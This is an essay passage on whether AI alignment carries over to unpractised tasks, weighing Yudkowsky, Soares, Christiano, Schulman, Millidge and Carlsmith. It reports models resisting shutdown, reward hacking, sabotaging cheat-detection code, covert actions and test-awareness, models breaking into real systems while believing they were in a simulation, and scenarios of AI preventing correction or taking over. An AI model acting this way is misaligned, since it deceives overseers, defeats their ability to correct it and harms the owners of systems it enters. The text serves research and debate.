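The reviewer argued that companies can, and already do, train models directly for this work by scoring them on tasks such as studying a network's internals or spotting a system that cheats on its tests. The commenter who had defended broad transfer answered that models are much worse at these tasks than at programming, and are really bad at conceptual research, where people struggle to tell a good answer from a bad one. Companies might even automate the development of more powerful AI first, since more of that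 work is easy to verify. Another participant strongly disagreed and said that the best published results from automated researchers are in safety. Many safety experiments need little computing, so an AI can make more attempts for the same money. But the participant conceded that these results were not central examples of the work needed to align a superintelligence. If nobody can score that work cheaply, an AI cannot practise it a million times either.

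## Whether alignment carries over to tasks that were never practised

If an AI's ability carries over to a task it has never practised, step 5 of the argument requires its alignment to carry over as far. This assumes that the task requires conduct as unfamiliar to the AI as the skills it requires, which may not be true. An AI that has learned to report a failed software test honestly may report a failed chemistry experiment just as honestly, even if the chemistry is new to it.

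In points 12 and 14, Yudkowsky argues that a more intelligent system will have new options for how to act, as well as new subjects to work on. A weak system never has a realistic chance to overpower its developers, so they can't observe and score what it would do with one. They can stage such a chance in a toy setting and penalise the system for taking it, but he expects this to produce local patches that would break in a much more intelligent system. The system's ordinary honesty might therefore carry over to new tasks, while its restraint failed once it could really overpower its developers.

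### Why a goal might not carry over

Point 21 depends on a difference between beliefs and goals. Imagine an AI that designs bridges and scores well whenever an inspector approves one. If it has a false belief about steel, its bridges sag, its score falls and training corrects the belief. But its goal might be either safe bridges or the inspector's approval, and as long as the inspector is competent, both goals lead to the same designs and scores. They lead to different designs only when the AI meets an inspector it can fool, which may happen after training has ended. In MIRI's edition of the essay, Yudkowsky writes that questions about the world have something close to a single answer, while a choice of goals has "unbounded degrees of freedom". He adds in point 22 that general intelligence has a fairly simple core, which training can find, and that alignment has no such core.

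Soares goes further in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), arguing that growing ability would undo alignment. He imagines a company that trains an AI in many games and simulations. The AI learns to pursue goals described in English, to let certain characters remove it from a game, and to answer moral questions correctly. Every test goes well. Then the system starts to work in fields far beyond its training, which Soares calls a "sharp left turn". Its training against wishful thinking still holds, because accurate beliefs help with almost any goal, but its training to accept being switched off fails, because being switched off gets in the way of almost any goal. Yudkowsky compares this second kind of training to teaching a system that understands arithmetic to say, as a special case, that 222 + 222 = 555.

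Both men use human evolution as their example. Natural selection favoured whatever spread an animal's genes, and it gave our ancestors hunger and sexual desire because these helped to spread their genes. When people became able to reason about genes, they did not start eating and having sex in order to spread them, and they invented contraception. Yudkowsky notes that many of the links between desire and reproduction failed at about the same time, long after people had taken up farming.

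Human evolution is one case, and AI developers can do things that evolution could not. A commenter on Soares's essay pointed out that any successful way of aligning AI will exploit some difference between AI training and evolution, so the example alone cannot show which proposals will fail. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano suggests animal breeding as a better comparison, because breeders choose what to select for. He thinks people bred for friendliness and for accepting correction would quite likely have stayed friendly across the present range of human behaviour. He expects the method to break down eventually, but plausibly only far beyond current human abilities.

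The same commenter questioned whether good reasoning and the determined pursuit of goals have to develop together. The commenter compared them to matter and energy, which are the same thing at a deep level, although learning to harness enormous amounts of energy did not enable people to create enormous amounts of matter. AI might likewise become superhuman at science well before it resists being switched off. Soares's argument depends on the two happening close together, and his essay offers little evidence about the timing.

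### Why alignment might carry over further

*Alignment likely generalizes further than capabilities* (2024), by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, argues the reverse of Yudkowsky's claim. Millidge argues that it is easier to learn what people value, and to judge whether an outcome fits those values, than to bring the outcome about. Language models read a great deal of human writing about right and wrong before anyone trains them to act, so they come to understand values with almost no extra training. Agents, by contrast, still struggle to carry out long plans in the real world. A person who could never negotiate a peace treaty can often tell whether one is fair, and an AI might likewise be able to judge outcomes that it can't bring about.

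John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, accepted in the comments under Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* that the world corrects an AI's beliefs and tactics but not its goal. He argued that developers might therefore be able to establish a good goal while the system is weak and have it stay in place as the system grows stronger. He also cited OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. A few thousand examples of following instructions had greatly improved its behaviour on a wide range of language tasks. Making a language model behave well seemed much easier to him than teaching it a new skill.

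Soares had already considered this kind of evidence. He expects systems to improve on tests of moral knowledge but doesn't count that against his view, because a system can know what people value without caring about it. He notes that chimpanzees learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, but that this is no reason to expect a more intelligent chimpanzee to give up its hunger drive for the sake of its genes. This is a good reply to Millidge's claim about understanding. It is weaker against Schulman's, because InstructGPT's behaviour changed as well as what it could say about values. Soares admits that sceptics may see no decisive evidence until it is too late, which he calls an "inconvenient property" of his position.

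An AI can also keep its goal but come to interpret it differently. Another commenter, Vaniver, gave the example of an AI that seeks "pleasant tastes" and asked what it would count as pleasant once it became much more capable. Schulman answered that current models learn most of their concepts before developers train them to pursue goals, so the concepts may already be stable. Vaniver agreed that this seemed good, but guessed that the later training would change exactly the concepts closest to the goal.

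Although Christiano disagrees with Yudkowsky on some of this, he agrees that an AI will learn a good model of the world more robustly than a habit of trying to help people. The respondents in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* also had mixed views. One agreed with point 21, and another mostly agreed but took hope from people's ability to extend their own values to new situations. On point 22, one suggested that "help this agent" might be a fairly simple core for alignment after all.

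### Getting there in small steps

Christiano's main objection is that nobody needs to go from safe practice tasks to a world-changing one in a single step. He also calls Yudkowsky's treatment of generalization "generally pretty sloppy". He thinks many of the individual points are roughly right but too imprecise to support a conclusion several inferences later. He says people could learn a lot in advance about how neural networks generalize, but that in 2022 they mostly did not know.

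He then disputes point 12, in which Yudkowsky describes the move from low to high intelligence as a drastic shift. He argues that no foreseeable way of building AI requires developers to align a weak system and then hope the alignment holds in a far stronger one, because they can keep training the system as its intelligence gradually increases. This fits one DeepMind respondent's suggestion to train in the dangerous setting itself, since with continuous training each new level of ability becomes part of the training distribution soon after the system reaches it.

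But point 11 involves a gap between tasks as well as between levels of intelligence. Developers may have trained a system at every level of intelligence up to its present one without it ever having built nanotechnology. To narrow the gap between tasks, they would also have to raise the stakes of its work gradually.

Schulman proposed that developers increase the stakes, the length of the tasks and the AI's independence a little at a time, so that it would only have to generalize slightly beyond its training. Each system could also help people supervise its successor before they gave the successor any power. Yudkowsky asked what, exactly, developers would do "in this nice iterated fashion" before a competitor destroyed the world six months later. Schulman suggested alignment research, regulatory bodies and monitoring systems. This exchange is about how large the task has to be, and doesn't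 address whether alignment survives a small step beyond training. Schulman's answer is close to Christiano's hope that many contributions can take the place of a pivotal act.

Vaniver raised the difficulty that some abilities may arrive all at once, while others grow smoothly, such as how much of the multiplication table a network has memorised. Vaniver guessed that a network trained on longer and longer multiplication problems would memorise answers up to a certain length, then work out how to multiply and suddenly handle much longer problems, so that a little extra training would produce a large change in ability. Schulman accepted that abilities sometimes emerge abruptly, but said that gradual deployment was still much safer than giving a new system an unprecedented, high-stakes job.

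He suggested that developers could also limit how far each new version departs from one they know to be safe. They could measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a given situation is

D = Σ p(a) log [p(a) / q(a)]

Here p(a) is the probability that the new version takes action a, q(a) is the probability for the old version, and the sum covers all possible actions. Vaniver worried that the total could be small even when the change was dangerous. Suppose the two versions behave identically except in one situation in a million, where the new one always takes an action that the old one would have taken one time in a million. The average divergence is then only about 0.000014, although the new behaviour might be disastrous. A limit on this divergence protects well against random drift but poorly against a system that searches for the worst action the limit allows.

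People still disagree about how often AI abilities jump. Christiano wrote in 2022 that Yudkowsky was probably wrong to expect sharp gains. But a commenter quoted in *reevaluating agi ruin in 2026* reports that Christiano now gives a slow takeoff, as he defines it, only a 40 percent chance. If progress is fast, developers will have less time to test each step before the next.

### When one step cannot be undone

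Small steps still leave some risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer takes 20 steps and that each has a 1 percent chance of a failure that nobody corrects. The chance of at least one such failure is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

Taking smaller steps helps only if each step's risk falls faster than its size. If the developer takes 40 steps and each is half as risky, the total risk is still 18 percent. If halving a step cuts its risk to a quarter, the total falls to about 10 percent. Gradual deployment therefore depends on small changes being disproportionately safe. That assumption is reasonable where abilities grow smoothly but doubtful where they increase suddenly.

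The calculation also uses the same risk for every step. Perhaps that risk is 1 percent because an AI misbehaves at 10 percent of steps and people notice and repair nine failures in ten. At some point, however, the AI becomes able to prevent the repair. If it can do so only at the last step, the risk there is the full 10 percent and the overall risk rises to 26 percent. If it can do so at each of the last five steps, the overall risk is 49 percent. None of those steps has to be larger than the ones before it. A slight improvement in an AI's ability to break into computers might be enough to prevent its developers from switching it off.

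Christiano agrees that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try, meaning the first time failure would be fatal, but he thinks they can learn something from earlier failures. Yudkowsky argues in point 13 that many problems will appear only after AIs become able to deceive their developers, so early experiments will miss them. Christiano answers that people can study deception in advance, and that if they solve it they will be able to observe the later problems too. Solving deception is therefore extremely important, since a deceptive system would make every later test unreliable.

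In *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines what counts as such a try. He concentrates on the moment when AIs first become able to disempower humanity if they choose to. One AI might be able to do this alone, or several might manage it, either by coordinating or by all seeking power at about the same time. Carlsmith thinks people could plausibly prevent any single AI from ever reaching that position, and should try, but that it would be harder to keep AIs in general from reaching it while superhuman agents work throughout the economy. This distinction matters if a nanotechnology project divides its work among a thousand AI agents. Perhaps none of them could do much harm alone, but if they are copies of one model, they may all fail in the same way.

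In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), Carlsmith describes the central difficulty as generalization without room for mistakes, much as Yudkowsky does in point 10. He proposes that developers first make sure an AI follows instructions in safe settings and is not just pretending to. They should then study how its behaviour carries over from one safe setting to another, so that they can learn to predict how it will behave in a dangerous one. These experiments can test whether alignment tends to survive a change of task, although they cannot reproduce the final move from safe settings to a dangerous one.

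### What has happened when the task changed

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic ran an experiment of this kind in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a program exit early so that its tests appear to pass. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's training that allowed such cheating. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12 percent of the time.

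The researchers next gave the model ordinary safety training, using prompts that resembled conversations with a chatbot. It then behaved well in conversations, but it was still misaligned when it worked as an agent, using tools to carry out tasks. Yudkowsky predicts this pattern, in which good behaviour does not carry over from the setting where developers trained it. The two settings were not even very different, since the same company trains the same models for both.

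The remedies are more encouraging. Safety training on a wider variety of prompts was effective, which supports the DeepMind respondent's suggestion to train in the setting that matters, at least where people can survive the failures. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case also helped. It kept cheating, but most of the wider misalignment did not develop. The same behaviour therefore generalized quite differently depending on how the instructions described it, which gives developers some influence over what a model learns beyond choosing which actions to reward.

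*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt by researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, to train good conduct that would carry over to new tasks. The researchers taught models to reason about written principles against deception before acting. They then looked for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test, in 26 evaluations, with more than 180 environments, that differed from the training tasks. OpenAI's model o3 took covert actions 13 percent of the time before the training and 0.4 percent afterwards.

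This is some of the best evidence that principles a model learned on some tasks can carry over to others. However, a rate of 0.4 percent still means about four covert actions in a thousand such tasks. The models also often wrote in their reasoning that someone was probably testing them. The researchers found that this awareness made covert actions less common, and they could not rule out that it accounted for part of the improvement. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test has learned to seek something like the inspector's approval in the bridge example, and it could behave worse on a real task than it did in the test.

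In 2026 the opposite confusion caused harm. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic (2026) examined four cases in which its Claude models broke into outside systems during security exercises. The models' instructions said that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It judged this behaviour misaligned, although it found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

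The incidents are a small example of the third outcome that point 11 allows, in which ability carries over and alignment does not. The models' skills from simulated networks worked on real ones, but the models did not adopt the caution that real networks require. The false instructions explain part of this, and a model that believes it is in a simulation is not showing a wish to harm anyone. But developers who practise dangerous tasks safely will often have to use simulations, and a system that learns to be reckless there may also be reckless in the real world. As Christiano expected of early failures, people were able to investigate these afterwards, because the models were not yet capable of preventing it.

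### Christiano's warning

In November 2026 Christiano said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (*'Sock puppets'*, Forbes Australia, 2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading.

In his 2022 essay, Christiano already thought there was a good chance that AI systems would deliberately and irreversibly disempower humanity, so this is not a conversion to Yudkowsky's view. He thought the disempowerment might happen in an abrupt coup, and that AI could go from having large effects on the world to making it unrecognisable in years, or possibly months. But he objected to the claim that developers must make one enormous leap with no useful practice beforehand.

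Continuous training avoids that leap, but it doesn't help if the scores are wrong at every stage. In 2022 Christiano doubted that an arbitrarily intelligent AI could safely maximise any fixed scoring method. He was most hopeful about methods in which the scoring becomes more intelligent along with the system it scores. If models are now learning to game their graders, the scoring has not kept up. He had also warned that companies could probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing would force them to solve it in time. Developers could then proceed gradually, with chances to learn at each step, and still move on before correcting the problems they found.
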